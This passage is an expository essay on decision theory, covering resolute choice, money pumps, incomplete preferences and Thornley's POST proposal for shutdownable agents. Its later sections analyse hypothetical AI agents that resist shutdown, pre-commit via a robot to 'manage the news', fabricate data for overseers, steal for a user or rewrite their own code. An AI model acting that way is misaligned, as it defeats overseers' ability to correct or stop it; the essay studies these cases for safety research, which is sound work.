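### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the main defence of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the chapter *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, he argues that agents who violate independence, or who lack a stable ordering of their options, need not end up with a dominated plan. In the next chapter, *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he points out that a sophisticated agent will pay an entrepreneur a modest fee to manage its affairs, even though it would do better,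 however events turned out, by doing the same job itself for free.

McClennen's opponents reply that an agent can't bind itself by resolve alone. They argue that people make resolutions but later choose as if the decision had just begun, so a plan that requires resolve isn't really available. McClennen answers that the later self often has a stake in the plan too. In the Allais case, an agent that distrusts its later self pays a dollar at the start, and the later self then holds the risky ticket minus a dollar. Under the resolute plan, it holds the same ticket and keeps the dollar. This gives the later self a good reason to want to be trusted, but it is still tempted to swap the ticket for a certain million.

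The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that people who give in to such temptations are mistaken about what they have reason to do. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell up and move to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone.

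The first farmer would be better off if he could sincerely promise to return the help. But he can't promise this sincerely while believing that he will have sufficient reason to break the promise. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on the agent's life, including the agreements it makes possible. By that standard, the farmer should be someone who returns the help, and he should return it when the time comes.

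Gauthier thinks an agent should decide whether to keep a commitment by comparing how its life will go if it does with how its life would have gone if it had never made the commitment. This doesn't require it to keep every promise. Someone who offers $100 for an object, and later learns that the owner would have taken $50, should still pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to them. But someone who promised to meet a friend whatever happened, forgetting that they needed the time to prepare for an important interview, should cancel. Threats normally fail the test, because carrying out a threat that didn't work leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat.

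An agent that can bind itself to a suitable plan can avoid the money pumps, because it then gets for free what it would otherwise have paid for.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that isolates the disagreement. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money arrives in the morning, before the toxin is due to be drunk. The winner is free to change their mind and keep the money.

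The money is much harder to win than it looks, because by the afternoon it will either be in the bank or not, leaving no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Anyone who sees this at midnight will expect not to drink, and so can't intend to. Kavka concludes that intentions rest on reasons for acting, and that people can't intend at will any more than they can believe at will.

A money pump puts an agent in much the same position. Refusing the trader's first offer saves the agent one unit, and it has already saved that unit when later offers arrive, whatever it does then. But it will refuse the first offer only if it predicts that it will refuse the others, so this prediction plays the same role as the brain scanner.

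Gauthier would drink the toxin. He imagines a version in which the only way to convince the billionaire is to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would accept a miserable night for a million dollars. Deciding to drink earns the same money without the miserable night. If drinking is irrational, he says, a rational person has to find a way around their own rationality to get rich.

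Parfit (2001) objected that this view can make it rational to act on a disposition that has become disastrous. Suppose someone has acquired a disposition to ignore threats, without which they would have died some time ago. Now another person threatens to blow them up unless they hand over a coconut. The disposition has done them more good than the harm it is about to do, so on this view they should refuse and die. Parfit grants that the view has some appeal for promises.

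*Rational Planning Agency* gives pragmatic reasons for being an agent that makes plans, but argues that these don't fully explain why a plan should have force in a particular case. Similarly, Gauthier shows that people who would drink the toxin get richer than people who wouldn't, but it's less clear that he gives them a reason to drink it once they have the money. On that point, Kavka seems to have the better argument.

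Kavka's puzzle also depends on a clause in the contract. The clause forbids hypnosis, deliberate forgetting, and arrangements that would enforce the plan, such as hiring a hitman or agreeing to forfeit all the family's assets if the contestant doesn't drink the toxin. Without it, the contestant could easily win the million by using one of these methods.

### What happens at the moment of temptation

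In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson identifies six accounts of how a resolute agent keeps to its plan and rejects them all as replies to such arguments.

| Account | How the agent keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It acts against its preference at that moment | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so this is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to abandon its old preferences, they were irrational |
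| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan | Making a plan doesn't remove the ability to depart from it |
| Second-order | A desire to be steadfast overrides its other preferences | That desire belongs among its ordinary preferences |
| Fine-grained | It values an outcome more if it kept to the plan to get there | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about it now |
| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart | If it has no preference, departing isn't irrational |

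The fine-grained account is harder to dismiss than the table suggests. An agent might refuse the first offer in the upfront pump because it hates being money-pumped. Gustafsson replies that once the agent has turned down the chance to pay, nobody can pump it any more, so this hatred gives it no reason to refuse the later offers of B or C. It will then take B, so at the start it is choosing between B and A minus one unit. It could not rationally have kept A for free, so it has no reason to resent paying for A. This reply works only if rationality forbids an agent from caring about the plan itself, and Gustafsson acknowledges that such a restriction departs from a purely formal theory of preference.

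These objections are strong against the view that rationality requires an agent to follow its plans. But most of them concern what would motivate the agent to follow its plan at the moment of choice. An agent doesn't need that motivation if it has already rewritten its decision procedure to carry out the plan.

### Binding as a fact about the machine

Suppose a program can edit the code that will handle the trader's later offers, and it replaces "take whichever option you prefer" with "refuse". The new code will refuse the offers without checking the program's preferences or its memory of the plan. The same kind of edit would win Kavka's million if the contract allowed it, because a scanner reading the code at midnight would detect that the program was going to drink the toxin.

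Gustafsson answers that an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were separate options. A decision tree with no branch for binding therefore doesn't describe the situation of an agent that can bind itself. If we add that branch, we can also attach a penalty that makes it unattractive. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they cause trouble in even one possible situation, so on his view preferences that cause trouble for an agent deterred by the penalty are irrational in every agent.

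If we accept that principle, engineered binding can't defend any preferences against the charge of irrationality, but it can greatly reduce how much money an agent would lose. Suppose binding costs $c$ and the trader charges $f$ to leave the agent with A. The agent can then have A minus $c$ or A minus $f$, so it binds itself whenever $c < f$. The earlier pump, which took just over a million dollars at the first offer, could take at most about $10 from an agent that could bind itself for $10.

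Even the $10 is an avoidable loss, because an agent that refused every offer without binding itself would have kept A for free. Binding prevents any loss only if it is free, as it might be for an agent whose designers built it to carry out its plans.

### What each kind of agent has to give up

If an agent with circular preferences binds itself to a plan, it can avoid paying the trader, but only by taking something it would reject if offered the same choice afresh. The agent can end the upfront pump without paying in three ways.

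| Final holding | What the agent passes up |
|---|---|
| B | A minus one unit, which it prefers to B |
| C | B, which it prefers to C |
| A | C, which it prefers to A |

The agent also has trouble deciding what to bind itself to. The usual rule permits an option only if no available option is preferred to it, which rules out every plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a weaker rule that excludes an option only if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This rule permits A, B and C but excludes A minus one unit, because A is preferred both to that option and to B. Another rule from the literature permits the options in the smallest groups for which no option outside the group is preferred to any option in it. Those options include A minus one unit, so an agent that used this rule could bind itself to a dominated plan.

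Whichever of A, B and C the agent settles on, it prefers one of the other two. If it has bound itself to end with A, it would pay a little to change the bond to end with C, then a little more for B, and more again for A. The trader can sell changes of plan as easily as he sold swaps. So the agent must also block changes to the bond, but its preferences don't determine where it should stop.

(An observer who saw only one run would notice none of this. An agent that refuses everything and keeps A looks just like one that likes A best. The difference appears when the agent, offered A or C on another day, takes C.)

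Agents with preferential gaps can resist these arguments much more easily, because they need only the conservative account, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that planned to keep the egg finally chooses between the egg and the album minus a dollar. It prefers neither to the other, so it can keep to its plan without acting against its preferences.

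Gustafsson replies that departing from the plan wouldn't be irrational either. At the start, the agent rejected the album minus a dollar only because it could have had the album without losing a dollar, and by the last choice it no longer can. He may be right, but developers can still build a program that settles open questions by consulting its plan, as with Thornley's policy.

An agent that violates independence falls somewhere between these cases. If the draw comes up green, the bound agent keeps its 10/11 chance of $5 million and turns down a certain $1 million, even though it would take the $1 million if it were choosing afresh. But unlike the agent with circular preferences, it had a clear favourite among its plans, and it gets to carry out that plan.

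Binding makes no difference to the argument for continuity. An agent that will pay a penny to remove any risk of disaster, however small, does so in a single choice, so it has no later choices to bind.

### Does independence depend on forgetting what might have happened?

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agency, argued in 2022 that the usual defence of independence contains a hidden assumption. The money pump works only if the agent, on seeing green, stops caring about the possibilities in which the draw came out otherwise. Standard belief updating rules those possibilities out, but disregarding them when making choices is a further step.

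An *updateless* agent doesn't take that step. It ranks whole policies, each of which specifies what to do after every possible observation, and follows the one it ranks highest. That policy includes keeping the risky ticket, so the agent buys nothing from the trader. This applies only to the argument for independence, because the pump against circular preferences involves no new information.

Garrabrant thinks that agents able to reflect on themselves would tend to be like this. A coin toss shows why. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $50, and on heads it pays $1 million if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $50 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

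$$\tfrac12(\$1{,}000{,}000) - \tfrac12(\$50) = \$499{,}975.$$

After tails, paying loses the agent $50. An agent that expected its later self to refuse would change that self to make it pay, if it could. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't need to make this change.

Paying doesn't violate independence, even though the agent would rather not pay but prefers a gamble that includes paying. Independence compares gambles that are otherwise the same, and here the prize on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. An updateless agent can maximize expected utility over policies, and Garrabrant agrees that updateless theories are usually formulated this way. He also calls utility theory a mistake, which seems stronger than his argument supports. The argument shows that an updateless agent could have any complete and transitive ranking of prospects without being exploited by this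 pump, which removes one reason to accept independence without giving a reason to reject it.

One critic of both views points out that an agent that picks a single policy for its whole existence makes only one choice, so it has no second choice that could be inconsistent with the first. It is then hard to say what coherence would require.

Wei Dai raised an earlier version of this idea in 2009, about two months before he proposed updateless decision theory. He noticed that independence looks wrong when people are unsure which person they are, as they might be after being copied. Suppose two copies will share a flat, and each will get a prize. A television may be better than a stereo for someone living alone, but the two copies may be better off with one of each than with two televisions. From its own point of view, each copy has a one-in-two chance of being either person, but both prizes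 are real, so it matters how they combine. In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov argued that the same applies to uncertainty more generally.

### Fair deals

Garrabrant also gives a positive reason for violating independence, which is fairness between parties with different aims. His approach, *geometric rationality*, multiplies the parties' expected utilities instead of adding them. If party $i$ has utility function $u_i$ and weight $w_i$, the value of a gamble $L$ is

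$$V(L) = \prod_i \big(E_L[u_i]\big)^{w_i}.$$

In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. To illustrate the multiplication, suppose California is worth 5 to Alice and 10 to Bob, the other values are as below, and Alice and Bob have equal weight.

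| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Boston | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 5.8 | 8.4 | 48.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 5 | 9 | 45 |

If California is out of the question from the start, they choose Boston. If it is a possibility, they agree on Atlanta as the fallback, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much. This violates independence. But if the job falls through and someone offers to send them to Boston for a penny, they refuse, because they are keeping a deal they both considered fair.

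Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, took up this idea in 2025 in a sketch of agents as coalitions. Suppose two agents each want as much cake as possible, and merge into one that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. The agent with more weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, and the smallest bribe can decide who does. Tossing a coin would be fairer, but an expected utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser of a toss would want to back out of the result. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that each agent does best by following, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

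This seems persuasive for couples and coalitions. Garrabrant extends it to one person's competing desires, which needs a further argument, because it isn't obvious that a person must treat their wish for good food fairly when it conflicts with their wish for sleep.

Critics also deny that Alice and Bob violate independence. If "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" is a different outcome from "Atlanta, when California was never possible", a single utility function can assign them different values. Defenders of independence make the same reply about the mother who tosses a coin to decide who gets a sweet, and it works when the agent really cares about the history.

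The 2026 forum post that compared independence to Euclid's fifth postulate objects that such redescriptions could excuse any behaviour. One of its readers suggests a test in which the Allais gambles pay a charity and the chooser never learns the result, so nobody can feel disappointed at losing a sure million. Someone who still chooses in the Allais pattern must either care about the spread of risk itself or be making a mistake.

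The post's main argument is that Hammond's derivation of independence needs two conditions, and an agent can drop one of them by keeping to its plans. That is correct, and close to what McClennen argued in 1990. The post is less convincing about ergodicity economics, a theory on which investors should maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. The post's author presents such investors as violating independence because they bet differently when their wealth grows in a different way. Readers replied that an investor who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth would also bet differently in different conditions, while ranking final prospects by a single utility function. So the changing bets are not evidence of a violation.

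### When binding comes too late, or covers too little

Binding itself to a plan can't protect an agent from trades that came before the plan. Two agents with the same Allais preferences and the same options can also choose differently because one could make a plan earlier than the other. One agent, switched on before the draw, has bound itself to keep the risky ticket. The other, switched on just after the draw comes up green, has no earlier plan, so it takes the million.

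An updateless agent can avoid this by following the policy it *would* have chosen. Garrabrant imagines that Alice and Bob accept the California job without discussing a fallback, and the job disappears overnight. They ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and move to Atlanta. But this approach needs an explanation of how far back "beforehand" goes and why terms that nobody agreed to should count. Gauthier's critics make a similar complaint about his attempt to base morality on a bargain that never took place.

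Agents that can't bind themselves can also lose a great deal to someone who sells them the ability. Suppose a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the hitchhiker will pay $100 on arrival. The hitchhiker knows that once he is safe he won't pay, and the driver can tell. If the hitchhiker values his life at $1 million, he should be willing to pay up to $999,900 for a device that makes him hand over the $100, whereas a hitchhiker who could already bind himself would pay only the $100.

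Unforeseen options cause a different problem. An agent bound to refuse every offer is protected from the trader, but it also refuses gifts. A more flexible instruction like "do what I would have planned if I had thought of this" requires the later program to work out how the original agent would have ranked options it never considered. Gauthier allows an agent to reconsider if its situation differs significantly from what it expected. This avoids some disasters but leaves room for argument about which differences are significant. A rigid bond avoids that argument but risks a disaster like the one in Parfit's coconut case.

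### An agent with nothing wrong with its preferences

Binding can be valuable even to an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Suppose an agent simply prefers more money to less, and a trader offers it a dollar, then another, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has received, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay an extra dollar.

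Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that an agent unable to bind itself or influence its future choices must accept every offer in such a case, and so lose a dollar. They held that the agent can avoid the loss only by binding itself.

Gustafsson disagrees. If rationality required accepting every offer, the agent could predict this at the start. Its first choice would then be between losing a dollar and walking away without losing anything, so it should walk away, which contradicts the assumption that it must accept every offer. But his argument doesn't show where the agent should stop. If it plans to stop after a googolplex of offers, it will see nothing special about that number when it gets there and will want to continue. He tentatively suggests that it should take none of the money.

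It could also refuse each offer with a small fixed probability. If that probability were one in a thousand, it would accept 999 offers on average before stopping, and would be practically certain to stop eventually. But Gustafsson notes that when the random draw came up "refuse", it might be tempted to draw again.

An agent that can bind itself to stop after the millionth offer gets $1 million. No stopping point is best, since a later one always pays more, but any of them is better than getting nothing. So the fact that an agent would gain by restraining its later self doesn't show that its preferences are flawed. Gustafsson can still distinguish missing out on a gain from paying for something one could have kept for free. On his account, an ordinary agent that can't bind itself only misses out, but if Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne are right, it also pays for something it could have kept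 for free.

The table below assumes that binding is free, can't be undone and happens before the first offer.

| Axiom violated | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent | Self-binding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity (circular preferences) | Can trade its way back to what it had, at a cost | Pays at the start to keep what it has | Escapes, but must choose against a preference at some point and has no best plan to follow |
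| Completeness (preferential gaps) | May accept a loss, though nothing requires it; Petersen's rule prevents this, given plan-independent probabilities | Pays if it guards against its own later choices; Petersen's rule prevents this | Escapes without choosing against any preference |
| Independence | Starts on its favourite plan, abandons it and ends with a dominated strategy | Pays to remove a later option | Escapes by following its favourite plan, though it would choose differently if starting afresh |
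| Continuity | Pays a fixed sum for a tiny change in risk, with no sure loss | Same | Same |

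## Would an agent that can rewrite itself fill the gaps in its preferences?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by binding itself to a plan, without filling the gaps. But an agent that can bind itself or edit its own preferences might still gain, by its original preferences, from ranking the options it had left unranked. This could be true even if nobody is exploiting it.

The argument comes from Nate Soares, who writes about risks from AI. It persuaded John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, to give up his 2019 view that incomplete preferences are stable. Wentworth had pictured an agent with such preferences as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a trade only if all its members prefer it, so it never trades in a circle and nobody can exploit it. His main example was a financial market, which leaves no easy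 profits for outsiders but, he thought, maximizes no single utility function.

Soares replied that members of a committee can also make contracts with one another, and later wrote up their exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell then worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) through an example involving themselves and a pizza.

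### Two vetoes and a contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell have to share a pizza with one topping. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

A few times, someone offers to replace the pizza they have with another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new one.

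John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Their vetoes can't be treated as ties, because mushroom would then be worth the same as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni, which would make mushroom worth the same as pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, the two sign a contract. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, with no gaps left.

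Whether John and David both gain depends on which offers they expect. Suppose they will start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time, and will get one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. David's concession then matters four times as often as John's, and the simple contract leaves David worse off. So they add a lottery that takes effect as soon as they sign, in which John is certain to lose his veto and David has only a one-in-four chance of losing his.

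| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both vetoes lapse | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| With the lottery | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

John and David disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two toppings, so the lottery leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. It only replaces a 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni, a change they both want.

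The same method works for other patterns of offers. Let $p$ be the probability that John's veto lapses and $q$ the probability that David's does. Raising $p$ makes anchovy more likely, and raising $q$ makes it less likely. Start with both at 1. If anchovy is now less likely than it was without a contract, lower $q$ until the original chance returns. If it is more likely, lower $p$ instead. Because the chance changes continuously, some setting must restore it exactly. In the example, the condition is

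$$0.2p + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8,$$

which gives $q = p/4$.

A single agent with the same gaps would have the same reason to change. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so if it respects stochastic dominance, it prefers the last row of the table to the first.

### Which preferences would be stable?

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern. So do the egg minus a dollar, the egg and the album, because the lack of preference survives a souring, as strong incompleteness requires. The coffee drinker's preferences fit it too, with one lump as A, three as B and two as C. The argument therefore applies to intransitive indifference as well as to gaps.

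They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences always has some contract, commitment or change to itself that moves probability from a worse state to a better one. An agent without such preferences already has a utility function. Suppose it has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. Then it can't have a preference between X and Z either, because the three options would fit the forbidden pattern. So options between which it has no preference fall into groups, and if its strict preferences are transitive, the groups form a single ranking. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utilities.

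Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximizers are stable once agents can make contracts or modify themselves, because an agent with any strong incompleteness has a reason to keep changing. They leave open which utility function the agent will end up with, since John and David would each like the contract to favour their own tastes. But they think the agent would be left with a dominated strategy only if bargaining broke down.

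One reader objected that the lottery often fails to fill the gap in the pair's preferences, because three times in four David keeps his veto and the pair still refuse to go from anchovy to pepperoni. The objection seems mistaken for these three toppings, because the pair now prefer both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom, and a utility function can represent their refusal to swap anchovy for pepperoni as a tie. The lottery also doesn't have to be the best contract available. The argument works as long as some improvement is possible wherever strong incompleteness remains.

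A more important limit is that this utility function only ranks states and doesn't show how the agent should compare gambles. Even if every gap in the agent's preferences disappears, independence and continuity still need separate arguments.

### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch, and they point out that John and David are, oddly, short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign. This makes sense if the planning happens outside the system that trades. A designer, evolution or a training process might shape a system's preferences in advance, and the system might then trade one step at a time.

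If John and David also looked ahead while trading, they might want a pizza in order to swap it. Suppose plenty of vegetarians are offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom. Mushroom is then worth having whatever it tastes like. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing each person's utilities with the value of holding each pizza at a particular time, given the swaps still to come. But that value changes, since mushroom is worth less when little time remains for trading or when vegetarians turn out to be scarce. So the contract would have to fix a policy for responding to events instead of a permanent ranking of toppings.

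The deal also depends on John and David having the same beliefs. Suppose John expects them to start with mushroom 80% of the time and David expects this only 20% of the time. Each thinks his own concession will matter four times as often as the other's, and no choice of $p$ and $q$ appeals to both. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people who disagree about the odds can also bet or sell each other insurance, which might make a deal possible, but they don't work out how.

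### An agent that compares whole plans

Petersen replies that the gain exists only because of John and David's trading rule. They reject any pizza unless they both prefer it to the one they have, even if accepting it would lead to something better.

Suppose a single agent has the preferences that John and David share, and gaps where they disagree. It has a mushroom pizza and knows that if it takes anchovy, it can then swap that for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, it keeps the mushroom. If it compares whole plans instead, it can take the anchovy without first changing its preferences, because that plan ends with pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom.

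Petersen's rule for whole plans, Dynamic Strong Maximality, handles the uncertain case the same way. Before it knows which pizza it will start with, the agent can plan to accept or refuse anchovy if it has mushroom, and to accept or refuse pepperoni if it has anchovy. Refusing both gives the first row of the earlier table. If the agent can randomize, the last row is also available, so the rule excludes the plan to refuse both. The agent may still plan to accept both offers, or to accept the anchovy but refuse the pepperoni. A contract would add nothing, because the agent can already choose a plan with the same result.

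Petersen's theorems about dominated strategies imply the same in general. Petersen asked critics for an example of a commitment that the agent itself would prefer, rather than one that would suit its imagined committee members. No such example can exist where the theorems apply.

Some critics accepted this but suggested that the agent may have nothing to gain from a contract because it already behaves as if it had signed one.

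### Trammelling

Petersen calls this worry trammelling. Trammelling happens when an agent's past choices or commitments make it act as if its preferences had no gaps. If trammelling were complete, the gaps would make no difference to what the agent did.

When an agent knows which choices it will face, Petersen distinguishes what it may choose from what it happens to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule, for example, might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could have gone either way at the start, and its preferences haven't changed. The same is true of the agent that gives up the egg and then reliably takes the album over the egg minus a dollar.

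That argument is conceptual. Petersen's proofs about trammelling cover trees without chance events, in which agents discover choices they had never considered. If those choices lead only to outcomes that were already available, no trammelling occurs, and the agent can still settle on any outcome that was acceptable before.

When a new outcome becomes available, an agent's past choices can make it act as if it had filled a gap in its preferences. Suppose an agent picks the album over the egg, thinking that this is its only choice, and then unexpectedly gets an offer to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. But swapping would leave it with something worse than the egg it turned down, so an agent that applies Petersen's rule to its whole history always refuses.

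This has a limit. Suppose all possible outcomes fall into *comparability classes*, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. The rule excludes an outcome only if the agent prefers another to it, so it never excludes the best outcome in a class. If there are five classes and the best outcome of each is available, the agent can still choose among at least five outcomes, whatever it has turned down before.

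Ordinary gaps often don't divide outcomes into classes like this. Someone who can't choose between the egg and the album would probably take the egg if it came with a million dollars. They can compare the egg with the money to both the album and the plain egg, but they still can't compare the album to the plain egg. Since these outcomes don't fall into classes, the bound doesn't apply.

Wentworth thought the distinction between what an agent may do and what it does was the wrong one for safety. As he understood Petersen's rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought that being unable to predict which plan it would pick only meant that all the trammelling happens at the first moment. A machine that happens to pick a plan in which its shutdown button stays unpressed may then stop people from pressing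 it.

Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the same agent might choose differently if given the same options again. The plans that are acceptable at the start also show which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging for one another, so it has no reason to spend resources making one of them more likely. Petersen agreed that this alone would not make a machine safe to shut down.

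Wentworth's point is correct for a single run, since some complete ranking always fits one finished plan. But shutdown depends on what the agent would spend resources on. Wentworth came to describe the goal as an agent that spends resources to get better results both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, but never to change whether someone presses it. Such behaviour implies a gap in the agent's preferences, and a general theorem about trammelling can't guarantee that a particular machine will keep behaving that way.

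### Gaps and the off switch

The question became urgent for Wentworth when Thornley proposed using preference gaps to stop machines from resisting shutdown. The proposal starts from a theorem of Thornley's. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains it using an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If the agent uses backward induction, has transitive preferences and meets a few other conditions, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing when it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to get itself shut down when it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

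An agent with complete preferences will avoid both causing and preventing its own shutdown only if it is exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run, and any slight improvement to either option ends that indifference. A gap in its preferences between the two would remain after such an improvement. Thornley set out a solution along these lines in *The shutdown problem* (2024) and developed it further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025).

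POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. When lives differ in length, it picks between them at random. If the agent can also compare every pair of lives of the same length, the lives of each length form a comparability class, which is the structure Petersen's bound requires.

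An agent that picks between lengths at random won't necessarily resist shutdown at random. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so its real choices are between gambles that give every length some probability. In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and it loses one paperclip by resisting shutdown.

| | Early shutdown | Later shutdown | Expected paperclips |
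|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it always allows shutdown. Thornley derives this from the principle that an agent won't accept a loss to shift probability between options when it has no preference among them. For example, someone who likes five flavours of ice cream, with no preference between any two, wouldn't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.

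The argument works only if resistance uses resources that the agent could otherwise put toward its goals. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resistance takes time and computing power. Critics suggested exceptions, such as a machine with idle capacity, or one that can fabricate data for its overseers with fewer resources than it needs to gather real data. Thornley accepts that some exceptions will exist, but expects the resistance in them to be accidental, or else to take few resources and be easy to notice.

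Thornley argues that money pumps give such an agent no reason to complete its preferences in advance, because it can stick to a plan. In an earlier exchange, he said that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences. It doesn't reverse preferences the agent already has, and the agent in the table already prefers to allow shutdown.

The finished agent has no gaps in its preferences over the options it will actually face. Those options always give some probability to the same lengths, and the 2025 paper adds conditions that fix how much a gain at one length counts against a loss at another. The agent then acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Designers use the gaps during training to produce an agent that later ignores the chances of different lengths. So an agent can have complete preferences over everything it will choose between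 and still not maximize expected utility.

Ignoring those chances makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or $2 by stealing. Honest work gives it a 99% chance of surviving to the next step, where it earns $100 more, and theft gives it a 1% chance. The user's expected gain is $100 from work and $3 from theft, but theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent survives, so the agent steals. Thorstad argues that solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. This helps if they notice the theft before it does much harm, but they would have to find each kind of recklessness separately.

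### A contract over when to shut down

The contract argument can also apply to shutdown. Wentworth imagined a committee of two members, one who cares only about what happens if someone presses the shutdown button and one who cares only about what happens if nobody does. They could agree to seek shutdown in cases especially good for the first member and resist it in cases especially good for the second.

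Thornley calls this kind of behaviour "managing the news". A money-making agent is about to see the result of a coin toss. With one result, it will run for longer but earn nothing extra. With the other, people will probably shut it down early, but it will earn an extra $3 if they don't. Before the toss, it can build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf if the second result comes up.

| | Early shutdown | Runs longer, no extra money | Runs longer, extra $3 | Average earnings if shut down early | Average earnings if it runs longer |
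|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 40% | 50% | 10% | $2 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 10% | 50% | 40% | $2 | $3.33 |

If the robot is free, the agent builds it, because the robot raises average earnings in the longer life and makes no difference to earnings in the shorter one. But the agent would not pay to resist once the coin has landed. If the second result comes up, every longer life earns the extra $3 whether or not the agent resists, so resisting would only cost it money. The agent therefore has to bind itself before the toss.

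Thornley relies mainly on making this expensive. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent builds the robot only when it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that the agent will use the cheapest method even if overseers are sure to notice, because the agent doesn't care whether they then shut it down. If the cheapest method is secret, he expects the agent will mostly commit to shutting itself down at once unless the news is extremely good.

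These replies are weaker for an agent that can edit its own code, since it might not need to build anything. Thornley expects such edits to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks people can make them more so. But he acknowledges that the agent has a reason to make them. It favours resisting shutdown before the toss and allowing it afterwards, although it has learned only what it expected to learn, so its preferences violate independence. The money pumps for that axiom could then lead it to rewrite itself, even though its preferences have no gaps left among the choices it faces.

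## Would an agent rewrite its own preferences or its own way of deciding?

Filling a gap gives an agent a preference where it had none. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a harder job, because it must give up at least one of those preferences to make them transitive.

### Repairing a cycle

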